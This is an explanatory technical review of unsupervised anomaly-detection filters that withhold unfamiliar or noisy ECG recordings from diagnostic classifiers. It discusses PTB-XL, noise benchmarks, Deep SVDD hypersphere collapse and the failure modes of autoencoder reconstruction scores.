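# Unsupervised anomaly detection as a filter in front of ECG classifiers: what rejecting unfamiliar recordings does to diagnostic reliability

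## How an ECG classifier works and where the filter sits

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages that the beating heart produces at the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms, heart attacks, thickened heart muscle and faults in the heart's electrical conduction. An ECG classifier is a neural network trained to read these recordings. It gives an answer for any recording, even if the patient has a disease absent from its training data or the signal is too noisy for anyone to read. One proposed safeguard is a filter, a separate model that scores each recording before the classifier runs and withholds those that differ too much from the training data. The filter uses unsupervised anomaly detection, which means it trains without examples of the anomalies it has to catch.

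### What the tracing shows

A standard ECG uses ten wires on the limbs and chest to record 12 leads, each of which is one view of the heart's electrical activity. Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) show the heart in a vertical plane and six (V1 to V6) in a horizontal one.

*Electrocardiography*, by Cascino and Shea, describes the sequence of shapes that a normal heartbeat produces on an ECG. The P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike that normally lasts 0.07 to 0.10 seconds, marks the activation of the ventricles, the two lower chambers that do most of the pumping. A flat stretch called the ST segment follows, then the T wave, which appears as the ventricles recover electrically for the next beat.

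Different diagnoses depend on different parts of this sequence. To judge rhythm, according to the medical reference work StatPearls (2026), a reader checks for regular P waves, how they line up with the QRS complexes, and the width and spacing of those complexes. In atrial fibrillation the P waves disappear and the spacing becomes irregular. Signs of a myocardial infarction (a heart attack) are mostly in the ST segment, which rises above the baseline in two or more neighbouring leads during an acute attack. A deep or wide Q wave, the first downward stroke of the QRS complex, can remain from an old one. Hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, appears mainly as higher voltage. Under one common rule, a thickened left ventricle is suspected if the depth of the S wave in V1 or V2 plus the height of the R wave in V5 or V6 exceeds 35 millimetres on the paper (3.5 millivolts). A blocked branch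 of the conduction system widens the QRS complex beyond 0.12 seconds.

These signs overlap. Besides high voltage, hypertrophy sometimes causes a sloping ST segment and inverted T waves. A blocked conduction branch sometimes causes the same two changes. Cascino and Shea list eight causes of a raised ST segment, including infarction, pericarditis and hypothermia. A classifier's training data can therefore lack a disease but still include many of the ECG shapes that disease produces.

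### PTB-XL and the multilabel classifier

Most experiments on filters use PTB-XL, a public collection described in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022). It holds 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead recordings from 18,869 patients, made between 1989 and 1996 on devices from a single manufacturer. The first release had 21,837 recordings, but the curators later removed 38 duplicates. The annotations use 71 standard statements, and the diagnostic ones fall into five superclasses.

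| Superclass | Recordings | Share of all 21,799 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG (NORM) | 9,514 | 44% |
| Myocardial infarction (MI) | 5,469 | 25% |
| ST/T change (STTC) | 5,235 | 24% |
| Conduction disturbance (CD) | 4,898 | 22% |
| Hypertrophy (HYP) | 2,649 | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one recording can belong to several superclasses. In the first release, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, counted 15,239 recordings with exactly one superclass, 6,191 with two or more, and 407 with none. The curators divide the data into ten parts, called folds, and keep each patient's recordings in the same fold, so that a model is never tested on a patient from its training data. By convention, folds 1 to 8 are used for training, fold 9 for tuning and fold 10 for the final test. Every recording in folds 9 and 10 has been evaluated by at least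 one person, while some labels in the other folds may be based on a device's automatic report.

Because diagnoses overlap, ECG classifiers are usually multilabel. The network has one output per diagnosis, and a sigmoid function converts each output into a probability between 0 and 1. The five probabilities need not sum to 1, so a recording can score high on both infarction and conduction disturbance, or low on everything. The alternative is a single set of probabilities that must sum to 1, so a higher probability for one diagnosis leaves less for the others. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification*, reviewed 41 entries to a 2020 ECG classification competition and found that 24 of them, including all of the top ten, used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each diagnosis.

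A probability becomes a "yes" when it passes a threshold, and each diagnosis has its own threshold. Mert, Akdoğan and Üvet (2026), in *Multi-Label 12-Lead ECG Classification on the PTB-XL Dataset*, chose for each superclass the threshold with the highest F1 score on fold 9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). It weights the two equally, which a hospital may not want. Lowering the threshold for infarction reduces missed heart attacks but increases false alarms. Strodthoff and colleagues point out that thresholds have to follow clinical requirements rather than one global target.

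Even with familiar diseases, these classifiers make many mistakes. The best single model that Mert and colleagues tested got about 88% of the individual yes-or-no decisions right, but it got all five decisions right in only 60% of recordings. Combining five models raised that to 63%. This affects every later result that counts a recording as correct only when all its labels are correct. A filter can remove recordings that the classifier was never meant to handle, but the classifier will still make ordinary errors on the rest.

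If hypertrophy had been missing from the training data, the classifier would have only four outputs. For a patient with a thickened heart, it could answer "normal", "ST/T change" because of the sloping ST segment, or "no" on all four outputs. It could not answer "hypertrophy", however clear the tracing. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, give this as a main reason for checking recordings before classification.

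Hong and colleagues suggest treating a recording as a possible unknown rhythm when every output is "no". This simple test fails when the unfamiliar disease resembles a known one closely enough to trigger a "yes", or when the patient also has a known disease. For example, a classifier without a hypertrophy output may correctly report a conduction disturbance in someone who has both, with no sign that it missed the hypertrophy. None of the 41 competition entries had a method for handling unknown classes.

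### Unfamiliar disease and unreadable signal

A recording can be invalid because its diagnosis was absent from the classifier's training data, even if the waveforms are clear enough for a cardiologist to read. Noise from loose electrodes, muscle activity or movement can also make a recording unreadable, including when the patient has a disease the classifier normally handles well. Some recordings have both problems. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a filter to catch both, whereas earlier work had mostly treated them separately.

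The filter can withhold a recording because the signal is noisy or because the patient has an unfamiliar disease. A new recording can fix the noise, but a patient with an unfamiliar disease needs a doctor, since a second clean recording would also be withheld. An anomaly score is a single number and does not distinguish the two cases. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding motion-sensor data in future so that a system could tell movement from a change in the heart.

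PTB-XL consists of clinical recordings from patients at rest, so research on unreadable signals needs other data. The Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database, or BUT QDB, comes from people going about their daily lives. Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020), in *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, recorded 15 people with a wearable single-lead device, some of them more than once, for 18 recordings of over 24 hours each. Three experts graded the signal:

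- Class 1: the P wave, QRS complex and T wave are all clearly visible, and their start and end can be measured reliably.
- Class 2: there is more noise and fine measurements fail, but the QRS complexes are still reliably detectable.
- Class 3: even the QRS complexes cannot be detected reliably, and the signal is unsuitable for any analysis.

The filter studies treat classes 1 and 2 as admissible and class 3 as unreadable. This threshold is lenient, because a class 2 signal can be good enough to measure heart rate but too poor to judge an ST segment. The experts graded only three of the recordings in full. For the other fifteen, they graded two 20-minute stretches each, then added five more stretches, picked by eye, to get more bad signal. The proportion of class 3 in the database therefore partly reflects that selection. The database also covers only 15 people, which is a small sample regardless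 of how long they wore the device.

The third dataset, PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, includes three half-hour recordings of noise alone, one dominated by baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole tracing), one by muscle activity and one by electrode motion. To record them, physically active volunteers wore electrodes on their limbs in positions where the heart's signal did not show. Electrode motion is generally considered the worst of the three because it can imitate ectopic beats (extra beats from outside the heart's normal pacemaker) and because simple filters do not remove it easily. The database also contains twelve ECGs made by adding electrode-motion noise to two clean recordings at six strengths. Because the noise is added artificially, the correct reading is known even when nobody could recover it from the noisy tracing. Researchers can add noise to PTB-XL in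 the same way to obtain unreadable recordings with trustworthy labels.

### Score, threshold, accept or withhold

In the system that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, software first rescales the voltages in each ten-second recording and reduces it from 5,000 time steps to 512. The filter then computes an anomaly score, which is higher the less the recording resembles the training data. Depending on the detector, the score may be a distance from a fixed point, an error in rebuilding the signal or a measure of improbability. If the score exceeds the rejection threshold, the system withholds the recording from the classifier. Otherwise, the classifier runs and issues its diagnoses.

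This procedure doesn't use or change the classifier, so the same filter could sit in front of a different classifier with the same list of diagnoses. Methods that reject recordings based on the classifier's own uncertainty have to run the classifier first, often many times.

The detector's threshold has to be chosen separately from its training. An operator can set it using only admissible recordings, by deciding what share of them the system may reject. Finding the threshold with the best overall result also requires labelled examples of invalid recordings, which a clinic may not have.

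In cardiology a normal ECG comes from a healthy heart, while in anomaly detection "normal" data means whatever the detector trained on. A good deal of earlier ECG work combined the two meanings and trained on healthy recordings only, so that any disease would stand out. That makes sense for screening but would be useless in front of a diagnostic classifier. A perfect detector of healthy hearts would withhold all 12,285 PTB-XL recordings without the normal label, 56% of the collection, and the classifier would hardly ever receive a recording from a sick patient. The filters in these studies therefore train on both healthy recordings and known diseases, and a recording of an ordinary infarction should pass. To imitate an unfamiliar disease, the researchers remove every training recording that carries one chosen superclass, including those that also carry a known diagnosis.

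A rejection means only that the recording looked too unlike the training data for the classifier's answer to be trusted. It neither identifies a disease nor rules one out, and the patient may need urgent care. Ibrahim and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper that even a correctly rejected recording of an unseen disease remains clinically unresolved, and that a working system needs a rule for what happens next, such as a repeat recording or a review by a clinician. When the filter accepts a recording and the classifier runs, the classifier may still be wrong.

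### AUC, rejection rate and false rejection

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of an anomaly detector is the proportion of pairs, each with one invalid and one admissible recording, in which the invalid recording has the higher anomaly score. For example, if six admissible recordings score 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and four invalid ones score 4, 6, 8 and 10, the invalid recording scores higher in 18 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that guessed would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.0.

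The AUC describes the ordering of the scores without using a threshold, but the filter's effect on patients depends on where the threshold is set. The rejection rate is the share of all recordings that the system withholds, and a false rejection is a withheld recording that was admissible.

| Withhold scores above | Rejection rate | Invalid recordings caught | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
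| 7 | 30% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | 50% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 70% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

The AUC is 0.75 in every row. Catching the last invalid recording means rejecting half of the admissible ones. The harm this does depends partly on the classifier, because losing a recording it would have mislabelled matters less than losing one it would have labelled correctly. The simulations of the whole system therefore use system accuracy instead, which measures the filter and the classifier together.

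It also depends on how common invalid recordings are. In the example they make up 40% of the total. Suppose a clinic sees 100 recordings, only 4 of them invalid, with scores spread in the same proportions as before. The AUC is still 0.75. With the threshold at 7, the filter again catches 2 of the 4 invalid recordings, but now 16 of the 18 recordings it withholds are admissible.

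## Experiments on classifiers with no filter

Without a filter, every invalid recording reaches the classifier. If the patient has a disease that was absent from the training data, the classifier's output depends on which known diagnoses the recording resembles.

### An infarction with no infarction output

Suppose a developer removes every recording of a myocardial infarction from PTB-XL and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier has four outputs, for normal ECG, ST/T change, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy. It then receives a recording from a patient with an infarction. The table shows three results it could return, with made-up probabilities and, for simplicity, a threshold of 0.5 for every diagnosis.

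| Output | Result "normal" | Result "ST/T change" | Result with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | **0.81** | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ST/T change | 0.09 | **0.77** | 0.38 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Hypertrophy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

All three are possible because training adjusts each output to separate the recordings that carry its label from those that don't. No training recording showed an infarction, so the "normal" output was not trained to reject one. It will do so only if the infarction shares features with the diseases in the training data.

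The answer "normal" is the most dangerous. A doctor who trusts it may send the patient home, and software that sorts recordings by urgency may put this one at the bottom of the list. This answer is most plausible for an old infarction, when the ST segment has returned to the baseline and a deep Q wave is the only sign left. A doctor can't detect the error from the probability of 0.81, because the classifier learned to distinguish "normal" only from three other groups of disease.

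The label "ST/T change" is partly right, since an acute infarction raises the ST segment. A doctor who looks at the tracing because of this label would probably recognise the infarction. But the same label covers changes that need no urgent treatment, so a system that ranks patients by their labels could leave this patient waiting.

The effect of a blank result depends on how the software presents it. A doctor who sees "no abnormality found" will assume the ECG is normal, whereas "no known diagnosis fits" will probably lead someone to review the recording.

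### Reading a blank result as an unknown disease

The network in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology* (Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) has a separate yes-or-no output for each of ten heart rhythms. Two of these are forms of normal sinus rhythm, the regular rhythm of a healthy heart. One is for healthy people, and the other is for patients with an intermittent arrhythmia that doesn't show in that stretch of the recording. If all ten outputs are negative, Elul and colleagues conclude that the patient is not healthy, because neither normal output was positive, and that the recording contains a rhythm that isn't one of the ten.

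The rule needs a separate probability for each diagnosis, because a classifier whose probabilities must sum to 1 normally reports whichever diagnosis scores highest. Elul and colleagues give the example of a recording of a paced rhythm, in which an implanted pacemaker drives the heart. The network had no output for paced rhythms, and all ten probabilities stayed below the threshold. In another example, the patient had both atrial fibrillation and a paced rhythm. The network correctly reported the atrial fibrillation, so the result was not blank and the rule missed the paced rhythm.

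These single examples don't show how often an unknown rhythm produces a blank result, and a known rhythm can also produce one. Elul and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 1% of validation segments without a given rhythm would get a false "yes" for it. At those thresholds, the network recognised 80% of the test segments from healthy people and 56% of those with atrial fibrillation. The rest got a "no" from the output that should have been positive. If every other output was also negative, the rule would have reported a healthy person as ill with an unknown rhythm.

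Lowering the thresholds would reduce these mistakes, but it would also make the classifier more likely to give an unfamiliar disease a known label. In the table above, the rule would catch only the result with no label, because the "normal" and "ST/T change" results each contain a "yes".

### Recordings from other hospitals

When a classifier is used at a new hospital, unfamiliar diseases and other changes come together. Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) measured the combined effect in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*. They trained a network on 12-lead recordings from a Chinese competition dataset, using the nine labels that this dataset shares with two others. The labels are normal sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, three conduction faults, two kinds of extra beat, ST elevation and ST depression. They tested the network on 687 Chinese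 recordings kept out of training, 4,301 recordings from Georgia in the United States, and 20,214 from PTB-XL. They also tested an ensemble, which combines the predictions of 15 copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Test data | F1, ensemble | F1, single network | Calibration error, ensemble | Calibration error, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (same source as training) | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.026 | 0.047 |
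| Georgia | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.034 | 0.121 |
| PTB-XL, all recordings | 0.559 | 0.567 | – | – |
| PTB-XL, "normal" label matched to training | 0.699 | – | 0.045 | 0.115 |

The two PTB-XL rows differ because of a labelling convention. In the Chinese data, "normal" never appears next to another diagnosis. PTB-XL has one label for a normal ECG and another for sinus rhythm, which only means that the heartbeat starts in the usual place and is common in people with diseased hearts. The organisers of a 2020 competition had merged the two labels into one, "normal sinus rhythm", so 18,058 of the 20,214 PTB-XL recordings had the merged label. If the network answered "not normal" for a patient with sinus rhythm and a thickened heart, that medically sensible answer counted as an error.

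When Barandas and colleagues kept only the PTB-XL recordings whose "normal" label meant the same as in training, the ensemble's F1 rose from 0.559 to 0.699. The labelling convention therefore accounts for about 0.140 of the 0.297 fall from 0.856, a little under half. This estimate is rough because the smaller test set also has a different mix of patients. Barandas and colleagues found no documentation of how the "normal" label was assigned in the Georgia data, so the fall to 0.736 there may also partly reflect disagreement over labels.

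Some of the remaining loss may come from differences in how common each diagnosis is. ST elevation and ST depression were among the labels that transferred worst, while the bundle branch blocks, in which one branch of the conduction system fails, transferred well. ST depression appears in 13% of the Chinese recordings but in fewer than 1% of the Georgia ones (38 of 4,301). Suppose a classifier finds 80% of true cases and wrongly reports ST depression in 5% of everyone else. Its F1 for this label would be about 0.75 in the Chinese data and about 0.22 in the Georgia data, even though its error rates are the same in both, because ST depression is so rare in Georgia that most of the positive results there would be false alarms.

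Unfamiliar diseases probably contributed too. Half of the external recordings had at least one diagnosis outside the nine that the network was trained to recognize. Barandas and colleagues consider this a possible major cause of the fall, but they did not measure its effect separately. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.92 between how much performance fell for a label and the distance between that label's training and test recordings in the network's internal representation. That distance was also large for the PTB-XL "normal" class, where much of the problem was the label itself, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the patients' ECGs were unusual.

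The F1 scores also leave out the most serious error, which is missing a disease outside the nine known labels. If a patient has atrial fibrillation and an infarction, a network that reports only the atrial fibrillation is scored as fully correct.

Training on more varied data helped only a little with hospitals outside the training set. Adding PTB-XL to the Chinese training data raised F1 on the Georgia recordings from 0.736 to 0.741. Adding the Georgia data instead raised F1 on PTB-XL from 0.699 to 0.728. F1 on held-out recordings was above 0.80 for every dataset included in training.

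The calibration columns in the table measure how closely a network's probabilities match how often it is correct. In a well-calibrated network, about 80 of every 100 answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. To compute the calibration error, Barandas and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between the probability and the share of correct answers. The single network was overconfident on all three datasets, with a gap of about 5 percentage points on the Chinese data and about 12 on the other two.

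The ensemble's calibration gap stayed below 5 points everywhere, although its F1 fell by 0.12 or more. Its probabilities remained fairly accurate on average, but its labels became less reliable. Good calibration on the nine known labels also doesn't show how the ensemble handles a disease it has no output for. Disagreement among the 15 copies can also be used to reject recordings.

### Adding noise to clean recordings

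Researchers usually measure the effect of noise by adding it to clean recordings at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, expressed in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the heart's signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 5 dB about three times, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, used 2,678 recordings labelled as atrial fibrillation, normal or ST depression. They turned a single lead from each recording into an image, because their network had originally learned to classify photographs. They used scalograms, which show which frequencies are present over time, and attractors, which show the shape of the waveform but not the heart rate. On clean recordings, F1 was 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors.

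They then added the three types of noise in the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, separately and together, at a strength between 5 and 10 dB. Baseline wander lowered the F1 of a network trained only on clean recordings by less than 0.04. Electrode movement, muscle noise and the full mixture each lowered it by about 0.1 with scalograms and about 0.2 with attractors.

Baseline wander had a small effect for reasons that don't apply in every setting. The attractor method removes slow drift by design, and some recordings were too short to contain much of it. Venton and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the noise mixture and then scaled each type by the same factor, so the three types of noise were not equally strong.

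Training on noisy recordings prevented most of the loss. When the network was trained and tested on the full mixture, F1 was 0.77 with scalograms and 0.65 with attractors. A network trained on the mixture and tested on clean recordings lost less than 0.05. If a classifier trained with noise can classify recordings at 5 to 10 dB almost as well as clean ones, a filter threshold that excludes them will mostly produce false rejections. However, the experiment covered only three diagnoses and one lead, and a classifier that must also recognise an infarction needs finer waveform detail.

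*TRACE* (2026) introduced a network that ties each diagnosis to a fixed part of its internal representation, and compared it with nine others under the same conditions on PTB-XL and two further datasets. The disturbances were applied only to the test recordings. Random noise had a standard deviation one fifth of the signal's, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB. The drift was a slow wave with two cycles in ten seconds, at a ratio of about 3 dB. In a third test, two of the twelve leads were blank. The table gives the F1 scores on PTB-XL, averaged over the five superclasses, for five of the ten models.

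| Model | Clean | Random noise | Drift | Two leads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet1D | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.304 | 0.631 |
| Inception1D | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.458 | 0.635 |
| Transformer1D | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.460 | 0.662 |
| ECGFounder | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| TRACE | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.521 | 0.673 |

Drift did by far the most damage, but it also had about twelve times the power of the random noise, so the table doesn't show that drift is worse at equal strength. The researchers added the 0.2 Hz drift after the recordings had passed through an ordinary preprocessing filter that blocks frequencies below 0.5 Hz, which would have removed it. The test therefore represents a hospital where that filter is missing or fails. ECGFounder, which was pretrained on more than ten million recordings, lost only 0.047.

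The random noise looks almost harmless on PTB-XL, but the same noise cut Inception1D's F1 on the Georgia data from 0.610 to 0.479. A classifier's resistance to noise on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of its resistance on another. *TolerantECG* (2025) compared several models on PTB-XL and found that AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, fell for every model as noise increased. For most models, AUC fell much more when noise and missing leads occurred together.

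### Which diagnoses noise affects

*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) describes baseline wander as slow and muscle noise as fast. Slow drift mainly makes the level of the ST segment harder to judge. Fast noise can hide small features such as the P wave, while the tall QRS complex remains visible.

*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested the classification of single heartbeats with random noise and baseline wander added at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12 and 6 dB. Baseline wander had almost no effect. Random noise made little difference down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB it hid the P and T waves and left the QRS complex recognisable. Performance at 6 dB fell mostly on ventricular beats (which start in the lower chambers), supraventricular beats (which start above them) and fusion beats (which blend a normal beat with a ventricular one). Supraventricular and fusion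 beats are also rare in the data, so their scores rest on few examples.

Atrial fibrillation detection tolerates moderate noise better, at least when a network can use the irregular spacing of the QRS complexes. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) added baseline wander, power-line interference and muscle noise to test recordings, and its detector's performance fell very little at 10 dB.

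Similarly, the network in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) stayed above 96% accuracy under every disturbance in its tests. In an analysis of which parts of the heartbeat influenced its answers, the QRS complex had a weight of 61.4% on clean signals and 58.9% with random noise at 10 dB. But overall accuracy can stay high despite losses on rare types of beat, which are the types on which performance fell in *DeepArrhythmia*.

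In experiments by Venton and colleagues, noise lowered F1 most for the "normal" class when the network had trained on clean recordings. The drop can mean that the network reported disease in healthy people or that it called sick people healthy. The first error leads to unnecessary tests, and the second can leave a serious condition untreated. F1 combines the two errors, so the result doesn't show which one noise made more common.

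All of these studies added artificial disturbances or recorded noise to existing ECGs. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) used the noise already present in clinical recordings. The researchers trained a single-lead classifier to tell atrial fibrillation (1,780 recordings) from sinus rhythm (8,125 recordings), and its accuracy fell as estimated signal quality fell. The study cannot show how much of this drop was due to noise, because patients who are too ill to lie still may also have ECGs that are harder to read for other reasons.

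## Theory: how each detector scores a recording and where it can fail

A filter can prevent the classifier's errors only if its anomaly score is higher for the recordings that cause them. Since the filter has no anomalies to learn from, each type of detector learns some other task, such as rebuilding a recording from a compressed copy. Its designers assume, sometimes wrongly, that it will do this task worse on an unfamiliar recording.

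In 2025 Ibrahim and colleagues compared six detectors. Each one takes a PTB-XL recording as 6,144 numbers (12 leads with 512 time steps each) and turns them into one score. For each detector, they tried 100 randomly chosen network designs, each with at most 512,000 parameters. The last column of the table shows how many times the network has to run to score one recording.

| Detector | Training task | Anomaly score | Runs per score |
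|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Move admissible recordings close to a fixed point | Squared distance from that point | 1 |
| Autoencoder | Compress and rebuild recordings | Rebuilding error | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder | The same, with a penalty on unusual compressed codes | Rebuilding error | 1 |
| Masked reconstruction | Fill in hidden time steps | Sum of the errors over all time steps | 512 |
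| Normalizing flow | Raise the estimated probability density of admissible recordings | Negative logarithm of the density | 1 |
| Diffusion model | Remove added noise | Error after partial noising and repair | One per denoising step |

A large network can require more computation per run than a small one, but a detector that needs hundreds of runs is at a clear disadvantage on a battery-powered device.

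### Deep SVDD and the collapse to a constant

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep SVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description) in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A neural network φ turns each recording x into a shorter list of numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. The networks that Ibrahim and colleagues selected produce 128 or 512 numbers. Before training, the developer fixes one point c as the centre. Training then adjusts the network's weights W to minimise

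(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

where n is the number of training recordings. The first term is the average squared distance between the recordings' points and the centre. The second adds up the squared weights of every layer l and, multiplied by a small constant λ, discourages large weights. The score of a new recording is its own squared distance, s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

Ruff and colleagues also describe a version that shrinks a sphere of radius R around the centre and penalises only the recordings that fall outside it. The setting ν limits the share of training recordings that can fall outside, which helps if the training data may contain a few anomalies.

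Neither version constrains where an anomaly will land. To bring all admissible recordings to nearly the same point, the network has to ignore features that vary among them, but it can still respond to features they share. Most admissible recordings have clear QRS complexes, so a recording in which movement has hidden them should land far from the centre. A recording that shows a disease withheld from training may land close to the centre, because the network may ignore the features that reveal the disease. If the training data include hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, the network may learn to ignore the sloping ST segment that occurs in both, and then also ignore it in a patient with an unfamiliar disease. This possibility follows from the objective, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether it occurs in their networks.

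The objective also has a useless perfect solution, in which the network gives the same output for every input. Take a network with one input and one output, φ(x) = wx + b, and a centre at 3. With w = 0 and b = 3, the output is 3 for any x. Every training recording sits exactly on the centre, but so does every anomaly, and all scores are 0. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that three design choices make it possible:

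- **A movable centre.** If all weights are zero, the network gives some constant output. If training can also move the centre, it can place the centre on that output, and the distance becomes zero.
- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, like b in the example. A layer with zero weights and a suitable bias produces a constant, which the later layers can turn into c.
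- **Bounded activation functions.** An activation function is the non-linear step at the end of a layer. Some of them, such as the sigmoid, level off at a maximum. Large weights can push such a unit to its maximum for every input, and it then acts as a bias for the next layer.

Their remedy is to leave out bias terms, use an activation without an upper limit and fix the centre before training. A common activation of this kind is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They set the centre to the untrained network's average output on some training data, as long as this differs from the output with all weights at zero. Ibrahim and colleagues also fix the centre from the initial network.

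The proofs identify designs that allow a constant output, but they don't guarantee that a network without those features learns anything useful, and collapse is still a concern. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent it as a recurring question for this family of methods, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists it among the weaknesses of plain Deep SVDD. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) uses two extra penalty terms to prevent collapse without restricting the network's design. *DASVDD* (2021) adds a reconstruction error to the objective, because a network with a constant output can't reconstruct different inputs. This allows the centre to move during training, but it also adds a setting that balances the two errors, and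 a bad value lets one of them dominate.

Even without a collapse, distance from the centre can be a poor score. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that the objective makes distances small but doesn't spread the training points evenly around the centre. Large parts of the sphere can be empty, and an anomaly that lands in one gets a low score even though no training recording is near it. An ECG filter may be especially prone to this because it has to place healthy recordings and several diseases around a single point.

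The original experiments used images and treated one class at a time as normal data. Deep SVDD's AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 on handwritten digits, and from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships on small colour photographs.

### Autoencoders and a far-off point that scores zero

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a recording x into a short code, and a decoder, which uses the code to build a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average squared difference between x and x̂. The anomaly score of a new recording is its mean squared reconstruction error, (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where d is the number of values in the recording. Scoring takes one pass through the encoder and decoder.

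The length of the code is hard to choose. Ruff and colleagues point out that without any compression, the network could copy every input, including anomalies. If the compression is extreme, the network could do little better than return the average recording for every input. Ibrahim and colleagues tried codes of 12 to 1,024 numbers.

A short code doesn't solve the problem, though, as an example with two numbers shows. Suppose a recording consists only of the ST-segment heights in two neighbouring leads, in millimetres on the paper. In the training data the two heights always agree, with the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best autoencoder with a one-number code stores the average of the two heights and outputs that average for both leads.

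| Recording | Heights | Code | Rebuilt | Error | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Small disturbance in one lead | (0, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Marked ST elevation in both leads | (5, 5) | 5 | (5, 5) | 0 | 5.7 |

The third recording is by far the most unusual, but its error is zero because it lies on the same line as the training data. The autoencoder learned that the two heights agree, but not how high they normally are. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore withhold the recording with the small disturbance and accept the one with the marked elevation. An acute infarction, which raises ST segments in neighbouring leads, could produce the kind of recording that this filter misses.

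Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They start with principal component analysis, a method that finds the flat surface closest to the data and projects each point onto it. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the perpendicular, unit-length directions of that surface. The method rebuilds a centred recording x as xVVᵀ. Any point on the surface has the form a = kVᵀ for some list of numbers k, and since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

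aVVᵀ = kVᵀVVᵀ = kVᵀ = a

The rebuilt point equals the original, so the error is zero for any k, however far the point lies from the training data. A fully trained autoencoder without non-linear steps uses the same surface, so the proof covers it too. In the example above, the surface is the diagonal line.

The evidence is narrower for the non-linear autoencoders used in practice. Bouman and Heskes prove that the failure occurs in a small ReLU network whose training points lie on a diagonal. They also give a reason to expect it more widely, which is that far outside the training data, ReLU units stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. In experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed some regions well outside the training data almost perfectly. Sigmoid networks did better far from the data because their output levels off, but they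 sometimes had low errors in the gap between two groups of training points.

Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched its codes for unfamiliar images that it rebuilt with low error. One such image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. A network trained on 0 and 1 rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images. An ECG autoencoder trained on several diseases might similarly rebuild an unfamiliar pattern accurately if it combines features of familiar ones.

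These images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment doesn't show how often an autoencoder would miss anomalies that occur naturally. The failure also depended on the random starting point and the choice of digits, and it could disappear in one round of training and return in the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore advise developers to search their own autoencoders for such cases. This is practical with a two-number code, but codes of hundreds of numbers would need a more complex search.

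An ST change can also go unnoticed if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly, because the score averages the error over all 6,144 values. In an example from *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, the squared error during a short burst of noise was about 2.7 times the average over the whole ten seconds, so the overall score understated the problem. Averaging also dilutes the error from a disease that changes only the ST segment, especially since the tall QRS complexes can produce larger errors.

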